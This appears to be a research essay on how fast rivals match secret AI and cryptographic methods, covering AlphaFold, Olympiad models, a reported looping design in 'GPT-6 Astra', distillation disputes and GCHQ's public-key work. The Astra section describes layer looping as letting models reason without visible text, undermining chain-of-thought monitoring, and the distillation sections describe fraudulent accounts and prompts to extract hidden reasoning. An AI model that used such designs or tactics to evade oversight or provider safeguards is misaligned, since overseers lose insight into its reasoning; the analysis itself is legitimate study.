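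DeepMind released neither code nor a full paper for seven and a half months after announcing AlphaFold 2. It outlined the system in a conference talk, saying that it used attention and that a single network went from sequences to atomic coordinates. Minkyung Baek and colleagues in Baker's group then tried network designs that incorporated related ideas. They posted a description of their program, RoseTTAFold, on 15 June 2021, 197 days after the announcement. RoseTTAFold was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. A month later both groups published in journals on the same day, and DeepMind released its code.

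The talk gave Baker's group part of the method, although this is often told as a rediscovery from an existence proof alone. The group was also unusually well placed, with decades of experience with the problem. Still, it was the best academic team in the field, and it went from a distant second in the autumn to having most of the improvement by the next summer. It probably would not have moved as fast without seeing AlphaFold 2's scores.

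DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs did the reverse with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. In May 2024 they published the method, with pseudocode (step-by-step instructions in no particular programming language), but withheld the program and offered access only through a restricted website. After protests from scientists, they released the code for academic use that November. By early September, about four months after the paper, Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had already introduced their own models, HelixFold3 and Chai-1, and reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 3's on some tests.

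The two cases give a crude idea of how much a method helps a follower who already knows the result. Rivals needed about four months with a full description of AlphaFold 3, and six and a half with a talk about the earlier system. The difference is small, but AlphaFold 3 is more complicated, more groups were working on the problem by 2024, and the later followers came closer to matching the original.

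Isomorphic has since withheld much more. In February 2026 it announced its Drug Design Engine, which it says more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins unlike those in the training data. Its technical report gave scores and examples but did not explain how the system works. Of the protein cases, this one comes closest to showing rivals only that a result is possible.

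It is unclear whether anyone has matched Isomorphic's system. Outsiders can't run it, so they can only compare their models with the scores Isomorphic chose to publish. A drug company that did match it would have little reason to say so. If academic groups take much longer to match this system than they took to match AlphaFold 2 and 3, that would suggest that the AlphaFold 2 talk and the AlphaFold 3 paper helped them a good deal.

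### Gold medals in mathematics

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full proofs. The model solved five of the six problems under exam conditions, without tools or internet access, and three former medallists hired by OpenAI graded its proofs. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that the contest's own graders had given a version of its Gemini Deep Think model the same score, 35 points out of 42.

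Neither company published its full method. OpenAI released the proofs and mentioned general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. Google said it had trained its model on worked solutions and theorem-proving data, and that the model explored several lines of thought in parallel.

The results narrowed rivals' search for a method. A year earlier, DeepMind had reached silver-medal level with AlphaProof, which worked in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof needed up to three days for a problem. The new models wrote ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limit, so rivals learned that formal language was unnecessary. The demonstrations did not show how to reward such a model, which is hard because no simple automatic check can determine whether a prose proof is valid.

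DeepSeek published one solution on 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, in a paper on DeepSeekMath-V2. DeepSeek trained a verifier, a model that looks for faults in a proof and grades it 0, 0.5 or 1. Verifiers can invent faults, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the faults were real. It then rewarded a proof-writing model for proofs that got high grades and for assessing its own work honestly. As the proof-writing model improved, DeepSeek used more computation to check its hardest proofs and trained the verifier further on the results. The finished model also solved five of the six Olympiad problems, and DeepSeek released its weights.

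DeepSeek's result matches OpenAI's and Google's less closely than the scores suggest. OpenAI and Google tested their models as the problems came out, but DeepSeek announced its result after the problems and their solutions had been public for four months. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google knows whether they used anything like DeepSeek's verifier, so DeepSeek may have reached the same goal by a different method.

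Knowing that the result was possible probably mattered less here than with GPT-3. After the silver medal of 2024, every leading developer expected gold soon. DeepSeek had been publishing work on theorem proving since 2024. Within days of the announcements, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, researchers at UCLA, reported that Google's publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the same five problems if it repeatedly checked and corrected its own proofs. In the first version of their work, they gave the model a general hint on two of the problems, such as to try induction. Their result suggests that existing models could already be made to solve such problems without much difficulty, and that several groups would have done so in 2025 whether or not OpenAI had announced first.

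### Astra and recurrent depth

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* drew attention to a technique called recurrent depth, or looping. If the report was true, it was a leak, but the idea was already public, so rivals stood to learn only that a leading developer thought it worth using.

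A transformer normally passes each token through its layers once, and each layer transforms the hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the network. A looped transformer runs some of those layers again before it produces the next token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its middle two layers three times, so each token passes through eight layers in total. Looping adds computation per token without adding weights. Safety researchers objected because it also lets the network do more of its reasoning before it produces any text.

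The technique has been public since at least 2018, when Google researchers proposed the Universal Transformer, which reuses a layer repeatedly. In February 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion weights and a variable number of loops, and let it use up to 64 loops when answering. ByteDance's Ouro applies its 48 layers four times. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with open weights from July 2026, applies its 22 layers twice. OpenAI staff knew this literature. A joint paper of July 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind cited Geiping's work and recommended that developers document any decision to adopt such a design, as flyingpenguin points out in *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old*. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a co-author.

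The literature lacked proof that looping is worthwhile in the largest models, and small experiments could easily have discouraged a company from trying it. The language-model specialist Sebastian Raschka describes a 2025 study in which an ordinary transformer beat looped ones at the smallest size, while a looped design caught up and often won at larger sizes. Estimates of the benefit also vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, mentions studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. A September 2026 study described by Raschka held computation per token, total weights and memory use roughly equal, and found a saving of only 6.8% to 18% in training.

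OpenAI has not plainly confirmed that Astra loops. flyingpenguin notes that the technical claims came from one unnamed person with knowledge of its development. Pachocki replied on X that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which fits either a few loops or an ordinary network with more layers. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which comes much closer to an admission. Raschka thinks looping highly likely, and by October Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* treated a change of architecture as fact. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architectural changes help models reason without writing out their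 steps, but this general finding does not show whether Astra loops.

If Pachocki's reply is accurate, rivals can rule out a version of Astra that loops its layers dozens of times. He said he was replying to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", so he evidently thought rivals might imitate a design because they believed OpenAI had used it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told him that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. The dispute also gave the technique a lot of publicity. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

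*GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026) records that two other developers released looped models that autumn. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by former OpenAI employees, released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November, 80 days after the report. The model has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times, so each token makes 48 layer passes (6 + 3 × 12 + 6). The company also tested a research version with a variable number of loops, according to *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026), from the Russian outlet iXBT. Going from one pass to three lengthened the tasks the model could do without written reasoning from 16 to 37 seconds.

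The Chinese company Z.ai followed three days later with GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion weights that runs 28 of its layers twice (iXBT, *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, 2026). Z.ai had found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones given the same computation, so it converted a model it had already trained. Converting a 30-billion-weight test model brought clear gains for about 10% more training computation. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 is as capable as models three or four times its size, but it published no benchmark scores for the model (Maier, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, 2026).

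The timing does not show that either company was following OpenAI. Ouro and Nanbeige came before the report, so some developers were already convinced, and a project that ended in November may well have begun before September. Z.ai's conversion needed relatively little extra training, though, so it could have been done in 83 days.

There is even less evidence about the largest American rivals. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* repeats a third-hand claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique. Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that outsiders had guessed in April that Claude Mythos used looping and had written code based on that guess. Neither article shows that either company uses looping in a released model.

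A rival who knows the name of the technique also has a lot of work left to do. Digisensus' *Looping Transformers on Top Open-Source Models* describes an attempt in October 2026 to loop the middle layers of two finished models without retraining them. Dozens of settings brought no reliable gain, and several made the models worse. Developers also disagree on the basic method. Z.ai got better results by converting a trained model, while Nanbeige's developers found that training a looped model from scratch worked better.

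A rival could also draw the wrong lesson from Astra. A demonstration shows that a whole system works, but not which part was responsible. Raschka thinks most of Astra's improvement came from better training data and recipes, and that looping helped a little. If he is right, a company that adopted looping to catch up with Astra would be copying one of its less important parts.

### When silence protects more than secrecy about the method

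The table compares the delays. For Astra, the delay is the time until another developer released a looped model, whether or not that model was comparable.

| Result | What rivals had to go on | Follower | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Full paper, no weights | Gopher (finished, not announced) | 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Scores and a talk | RoseTTAFold (slightly less accurate) | 6.5 months |
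| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Paper with pseudocode, no code | HelixFold3, Chai-1 | About 4 months |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Proofs and a few remarks on method | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 4 months |
| Drug Design Engine, February 2026 | Scores and examples | Unclear | Unknown |
| Astra, September 2026 | Press report naming a published technique | Inkling 2 Mini | 80 days |

Followers did not move faster when they knew more of the method. DeepMind had OpenAI's whole paper on GPT-3 and took about as long as Baker's group, which had only a talk to work from. The projects differ too much in cost and difficulty for a proper comparison, but the rival's readiness seems to have mattered at least as much as how much the pioneer disclosed. DeepSeek was already working on proofs when OpenAI announced its gold medal, and Baker's group had worked on protein structures for decades.

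A developer that keeps its method secret but publicizes its results may be protecting the less valuable secret. In the simple model of rediscovery, suppose that a demonstration raises the rate of rediscovery from r to r′, and that the method escapes by other routes at rate l. A silent developer expects an exclusive period of 1/(r + l), and one that demonstrates the result at once but has perfect security expects 1/r′. Silence gives the longer period whenever l is smaller than r′ − r. With the rates used earlier (r = 1, r′ = 3, l = 1), the silent developer expects six months and the other expects four.

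The value of withholding a method after showing its result depends on how much the demonstration raises the rate at which rivals rediscover the method. For GPT-3 the rise was probably large, because able rivals had not been convinced that such a model was worth building. For the Olympiad result it was probably small. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. He thought both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

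A company gives up more by hiding a result than by hiding only the method, because it can't sell a model that it hides, and it needs results to attract investors and staff. It can instead sell the product and withhold clues about the method. OpenAI did this only partly with o1, since its announcement gave rivals more clues than the product alone would have. Hiding a result also lets a developer escape outside scrutiny, and the joint paper of July 2025 recommended the opposite for designs such as looping.

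Keeping a result secret also fails if another lab announces a similar one. If OpenAI had said nothing about its Olympiad model, its rivals would have learned from Google two days later that a language model could win gold.

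## Rediscovery, copying or leakage: how independent the followers were

A short exclusive period is evidence against the value of secrecy only if rivals found the method themselves. If they copied it or learned of it through a leak, better security would have kept it exclusive for longer. In the simple model of rediscovery, perfect security multiplies the average exclusive period by 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of periods that end through copying or leakage. An average of six months stays the same if f is zero but rises to five years if f is 0.9.

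Nobody has measured f for AI methods. Most of the argument concerns one case, DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's Mark Chen credited DeepSeek with independently finding some of o1's core ideas, while others at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs.

### How distillation transfers ability without the method

A developer distills a reasoning model by sending it thousands of questions, saving the answers and training a student model to reproduce them token by token. A 6,000-token solution gives the student 6,000 corrections, one per token, while reinforcement learning gives one score per answer. A model trained by reinforcement learning also learns nothing from a question until at least one of its own attempts succeeds. Distillation therefore takes far less computation, and it works on models too small to improve much by reinforcement learning.

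DeepSeek demonstrated this by training six smaller open models on the 800,000 examples it had collected for R1, without using reinforcement learning on them. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on the AIME mathematics contest, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A company that trains such a student gains the ability without learning the method. So, strictly speaking, the first developer's exclusive period continues, even if its customers have left for the cheaper copy.

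Distillation and rediscovery can also occur in the same project. A developer that already trains its own models by reinforcement learning can use a stronger model to grade answers or write practice questions. It has then found the main method on its own but copied some of the inputs.

### A shortcut to o1

The Shanghai group that had tried to reproduce o1 with tree search soon tested distillation instead. By 22 November 2024, 71 days after the release of o1-preview, it had a model that matched o1-preview on AIME. The second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

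The group started from Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, and collected olympiad-level problems with numerical answers. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite the existing solutions in more detail and at greater length, and trained the Alibaba model on the results to get it used to writing at length. It then trained the model on tens of thousands of long solutions distilled from o1.

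| Model | AIME 2024 problems solved | Average tokens per AIME answer | Score on MATH500, an easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 9,083 | 85.5% |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 9,903 | 90.0% |
| Distilled model | 13 of 30 | 8,016 | 87.2% |

The one-problem lead over o1-preview could easily be due to chance. The teacher was apparently o1-mini, a smaller model OpenAI released alongside o1-preview, and the student solved only about 60% as many AIME problems as o1-mini. Still, a university group had matched OpenAI's first reasoning model without learning how OpenAI trained it.

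Huang and colleagues published the result as a warning. They wrote that other groups were widely using distillation without saying so, though they gave no count, and that this made it hard to judge any claim to have replicated o1. To show how little these groups disclosed, they scored each project out of 100 for openness about data, methods and tests. Moonshot's k0-math got 16 and DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview got 20, while they gave their own two papers 76 and 79. The low scores show that outsiders couldn't check where the followers' training data came from, but they don't show that anyone copied.

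They also warned that a student model cannot surpass its teacher, and that researchers who rely on distillation never learn to build the underlying systems. The first claim is too strong. DeepSeek wrote that reinforcement learning would probably improve its distilled models substantially, and there is no obvious reason why a student that then learns from its own correct answers would stop at the teacher's level. But the student's developer needs the reinforcement-learning method for that step, so the first claim holds for a company that can only copy.

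### The dispute over R1

Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Sacks did not describe the evidence, and OpenAI also declined to. Its spokesperson said only that companies in China and elsewhere were constantly trying to distill leading American models.

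OpenAI's records could at most show that people linked to DeepSeek had collected answers from OpenAI's models. An investigator would need DeepSeek's own files to find out whether the company used those answers to train R1. Nolan pointed out that this would make the accusation hard to prove.

DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The company acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, which include AI-written text. The longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* adds that some of these pages contained many answers from OpenAI models, but that DeepSeek had not included such material deliberately.

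This denial covers only the reasoning examples and the base model's text. DeepSeek also trained R1 on writing and factual question-answering examples from an earlier model's fine-tuning data. If some of those came from OpenAI's models, they could have affected R1's style, though probably not its mathematics. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American he couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's examples. But other labs' replications suggested to him that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it. The replications make copying less likely because they show that DeepSeek didn't need to copy, but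 it could still have done so to save work.

OpenAI had made copying harder by hiding o1's raw chains of thought and showing users a summary instead. The mathematics examples in R1's later training averaged about 6,100 tokens, including the model's checks and changes of direction. o1 did not normally display such text. Nolan suggested that o1's visible step-by-step answers could still have helped a rival, and the Shanghai group did get useful long solutions from o1. The group said this took careful prompting, and it did not publish the full procedure, citing OpenAI's terms of use.

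DeepSeek's account of where its examples came from also suggests that o1 supplied few, if any, of them. R1-Zero began reinforcement learning without any worked examples. DeepSeek then had R1-Zero answer thousands of questions, kept the readable, correct answers, and had people and another DeepSeek model rewrite them in a more natural style. These became the first training examples for R1. If the account is true, R1-Zero developed long reasoning before DeepSeek trained on anyone's examples of it.

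Even if DeepSeek did distill o1, that could have shortened only the part of OpenAI's exclusive period after o1-preview's release, because nobody outside OpenAI could query the model before then. Better protection against distillation could therefore have lengthened only the 69 days from that release to DeepSeek's first reasoning model, or the 130 days to R1.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models, and gave much more detail than OpenAI had about R1. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September, Anthropic extended the accusation to seven Chinese labs. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges to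 a single Alibaba operation.

| Accuser and date | Accused | Claimed scale | Claimed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Multi-step tasks, tool use, coding, vision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding and tool use |
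| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million exchanges | Chains of thought |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 15,000 users in related activity | Hidden reasoning |

Anthropic said it had linked the February campaigns to the companies through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. It also watched MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If Anthropic has described its records correctly, this is good evidence of systematic collection.

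Some of the prompts were attempts to get around hidden reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the thinking behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This text may differ from the model's real chain of thought, but a student model can still learn from it. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, using it as the reward model in reinforcement learning. To use such grades, a company needs its own reinforcement-learning method.

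The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the February total, but the Shanghai group had matched o1-preview with only tens of thousands of examples. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on what they had extracted from American models, but it published no experiment to support this. It also had an interest in the conclusion, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argued that distillation was making them look ineffective. A US government advisory of 8 September accused six Chinese companies of the same practice. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measured how much the Chinese industry relied on distillation.

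On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It said it had disrupted a campaign that began in July, and attributed the core group of accounts to people linked to Moonshot. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that this claim came from anonymous sources, that nobody had published logs or training data, and that Moonshot had previously denied building its models by distillation.

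Other replies from China defended distillation. When Anthropic first accused Alibaba in June, the industry researcher Tian Feng called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a common way to compress models (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the state-run Global Times). The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against cases that amounted to intellectual-property theft. The article also describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents, which found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. This confirms that the practice is common, but many of the users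 were building small, cheap models and not competing with the leading developers.

The accusations of 2026 are weak evidence about R1, because they mostly concern Claude and later OpenAI models, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model a month after R1. By 2026 both DeepSeek and Moonshot had published reinforcement-learning recipes of their own. American models could mainly provide them with training data and skills such as using software.

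Anthropic said its new safeguards had reduced the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. This could have shown how much the copying mattered, because the Chinese developers' next models should have fallen further behind if they had depended on Claude. But according to The Information's sources, the developers switched to OpenAI's models, which had weaker defences. Distillers can also buy other people's conversations with a model from third parties, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as harder to stop than direct attacks. One developer's security therefore does little to slow a rival who can learn similar skills from another developer's model.

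### People who change jobs

Researchers can carry a method to a rival without copying a file. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their competitors are based, has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872, so an employee can move directly from one developer to its closest competitor. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers took what they had learned from firm to firm.

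Former employees must still keep a company's trade secrets, but it is hard to prove that a competitor has obtained them. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI engineers to get source code and other confidential information. xAI's main example was Xuechen Li, a former engineer whom it accused of disclosing secrets while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

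Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI in February 2026, allowed xAI to try again, and dismissed it for good on 15 June. In her view, asking job candidates about their previous work does not amount to inducing them to reveal secrets, according to the Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* (Moreno, 2026) adds that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

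The judge ruled on xAI's allegations before any trial, so the dismissal leaves open whether any information reached OpenAI. It also shows how little protection a developer can expect from such a suit. xAI had to connect OpenAI itself to a former employee's alleged conduct, and a developer rarely has evidence of what happens inside a competitor.

Hiring doesn't explain the order in which reasoning models appeared. Senior researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May and August 2024, shortly before OpenAI released o1-preview, but Anthropic's first reasoning model came out three months after DeepSeek's. Nothing public suggests that these researchers passed on anything about o1, and Anthropic may have had a working model well before it released one. DeepSeek had fewer such connections. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned to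 China from abroad.

People can also pass on a useful hint without changing jobs. Someone may have mentioned an idea at a conference, in a job interview or over dinner, though people often explain simultaneous discoveries by saying the idea was "in the air". The two teams that published proofs about unclonable encryption on the same day had both heard the question at the same talk. In the autumn of 2024, one sentence from someone at OpenAI, such as "forget tree search, just reward correct answers", could have saved a rival months. Such a remark leaves no record, and neither speaker nor listener has much reason to admit to it later.

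### Testing R1's independence

Some kinds of evidence can distinguish rediscovery, copying and leakage better than similar scores or release dates. The most direct is work a follower did before the original came out, since nobody can copy the outputs of a model that isn't available. DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before o1-preview, so it did not get that algorithm from o1. The more important step was showing that rewards for correct answers alone lead a model to write long chains of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with this, but DeepSeek has not publicly said when they did it.

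One experiment in the longer version of the R1 paper may predate OpenAI's release of o1-preview. In it, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba released in August 2024. The paper's wording could mean that DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1-preview came out, or only that it chose a model from before then. If the first reading is right, DeepSeek had the core of R1's method before it could have seen o1. A dated training log would show which reading is correct.

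Shared mistakes can reveal copying, just as mapmakers have caught plagiarists by adding streets that don't exist. In December 2024 users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. The strength of this evidence depends on how often models that weren't distilled from ChatGPT do the same. Suppose that 80% of models distilled from ChatGPT make this mistake but only 5% of others do. Someone who initially gave copying a 50% chance should then raise that to 94%. But the web contains many of ChatGPT's answers, so perhaps 40% of models trained on recent web pages would make the mistake without any deliberate distillation. In that case the estimate should rise only to 67%.

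Some shared oddities result from similar training. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, and in early 2025 users saw o1 occasionally switch to Chinese while working on a question in English. A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't penalise mixing languages, so two developers could produce this behaviour separately. R1-Zero's messy text is also some evidence against distillation, because a model trained on o1's tidy summaries would probably have written more readable reasoning from the start.

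Independent groups also tend to solve the same problem in different ways, whereas a copyist usually reproduces the original's arbitrary choices. The clipping limit in GRPO is a small example. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which almost removes the limit, but left the value out of its January 2025 paper. Two months later, the *DAPO* researchers also reported that a tight limit held the model back, but they raised it only to 0.28. Because they chose such a different number, they had probably rediscovered a detail that DeepSeek had withheld.

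The same comparison is harder to make between R1 and o1 because OpenAI has never published its method. The available evidence shows only that several developers were pursuing their own versions of the approach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places o1, R1, Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math in one line of work but describes different designs. Kimi k1.5 also handled images, and Qwen2.5-Math combined reinforcement learning with a learned reward model and software tools. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math only a week after o1-preview, too soon to have based it on OpenAI's model, so at least one Chinese developer besides DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning.

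Finally, researchers can apply the follower's recipe to a base model that is older than the original. If it works, the ability cannot have come from training the base model on the original's outputs. Qwen2-Math-7B is suitable because Alibaba released it before o1-preview came out. The table compares DeepSeek's version of the model with Alibaba's own fine-tuned version.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
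|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B, fine-tuned by Alibaba | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 22.3% | 18.1% |

Students sat the 2025 contest in February of that year, so the base model cannot have memorised the problems. The scores are far below R1's 79.8% on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek was testing its own recipe. The *DAPO* group's result is stronger and more independent. Alibaba must have done almost all the training of the group's base model before o1-preview came out, and the group's finished model outscored o1-preview on AIME 2024.

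These experiments are good evidence that DeepSeek's recipe works without any text from o1, but they can't show whether DeepSeek thought of it on its own. The recipe would work just as well on an old base model if someone at OpenAI had described the idea to DeepSeek.

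## Methods that stayed secret for years

Outsiders can't study an AI method that is still secret, as they can study R1, which DeepSeek published. At most they notice that one developer's models do something others can't match, which could also be due to more chips, better data or a larger budget. Cryptography provides firmer evidence, because people who worked in secret later gave dated accounts of what they had found, and outsiders had meanwhile published the same ideas.

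### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand, and armed forces struggled to distribute and guard all their keys. James Ellis of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ wondered whether secure messages were possible without a shared key. As Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, this seemed so clearly impossible that nobody had a reason to look for a method. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. In the proposed scheme, the person receiving a call would add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper would hear only noise. The two callers would need no shared secret because the recipient took part in the encryption.

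In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could work the same way. He imagined three enormous tables that anyone could consult. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the sender the result. The sender uses this result and the message to look up an entry in the second table, and sends that entry back. The recipient, who still knows the original number, uses the third table to recover the message. An eavesdropper would have to search the first table backwards, from the result to the number. In *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008), that table has 2^100 entries, which makes it far too large to build.

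GCHQ's mathematicians and engineers spent more than three years looking for a formula to replace the tables. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, six weeks after he joined the agency. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and makes their product N public. The sender turns a message M into

C = M^N mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. To undo this, the recipient needs a number d such that dN leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). The message is then C^d mod N. Anyone who knows the primes can easily calculate d, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find large primes from their product. With the primes 5 and 7, N is 35, and the message 3 becomes 3^35 mod 35 = 12. The recipient calculates that d is 11 and gets back 12^11 mod 35 = 3.

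Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson soon added two methods, describing the first in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). The sender locks the message, the recipient adds a second lock, the sender removes the first, and the recipient removes the second. This requires sending three bits for every bit of the message. His later method is simpler. Both parties know a number x and a modulus q. One chooses a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, and the other chooses a secret number b and sends x^b mod q. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, so both get x^(ab) mod q, which they can use as an ordinary key.

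Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford proposed public-key cryptography in 1976, and that November they published a method that was the same as Williamson's second. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case.

| Idea | Found at GCHQ | Found outside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 (Ellis) | January 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 6 years |
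| Encryption using the product of two primes | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3.4 years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Autumn 1974 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | About 2 years |

GCHQ disclosed this work only in December 1997. It had kept Cocks's discovery secret for 24 years, but researchers outside the agency had independently found the same method less than three and a half years after he did.

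The early dates come from GCHQ's own papers. *Going to War over Prime Numbers* calls the parallels with academic research astonishing, if the papers are authentic and complete. The rediscovery appears to have been independent. According to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work. Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* reports that GCHQ had shared Cocks's method with allied intelligence agencies. That made a leak possible, but there is no public evidence of one.

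Secrecy also slowed GCHQ's own search. The agency took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's formula. Outsiders took 15 months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA, even though that paper contained neither a working example nor a proof that one could exist. Cocks found his formula in one evening. He told Chalkdust that his mentor had described the problem to him mathematically, as a search for a function that is easy to do and hard to undo, and he had just come from research in number theory. Ellis admitted that his own number theory was weak. Publication let any interested mathematician work on the problem, whereas GCHQ had to wait until a suitable person happened to join.

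GCHQ got little from being first. Computers were so slow that the method would have required special hardware, and the agency decided it was too expensive. Meanwhile outsiders found things that GCHQ had missed. Diffie and Hellman showed how to authenticate a message, a problem that had worried GCHQ. Ralph Merkle and Hellman invented another family of public-key schemes, based on a puzzle about packing a knapsack, which Ellis says nobody inside had anticipated. (Shamir broke the original version in 1982.)

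### Differential cryptanalysis

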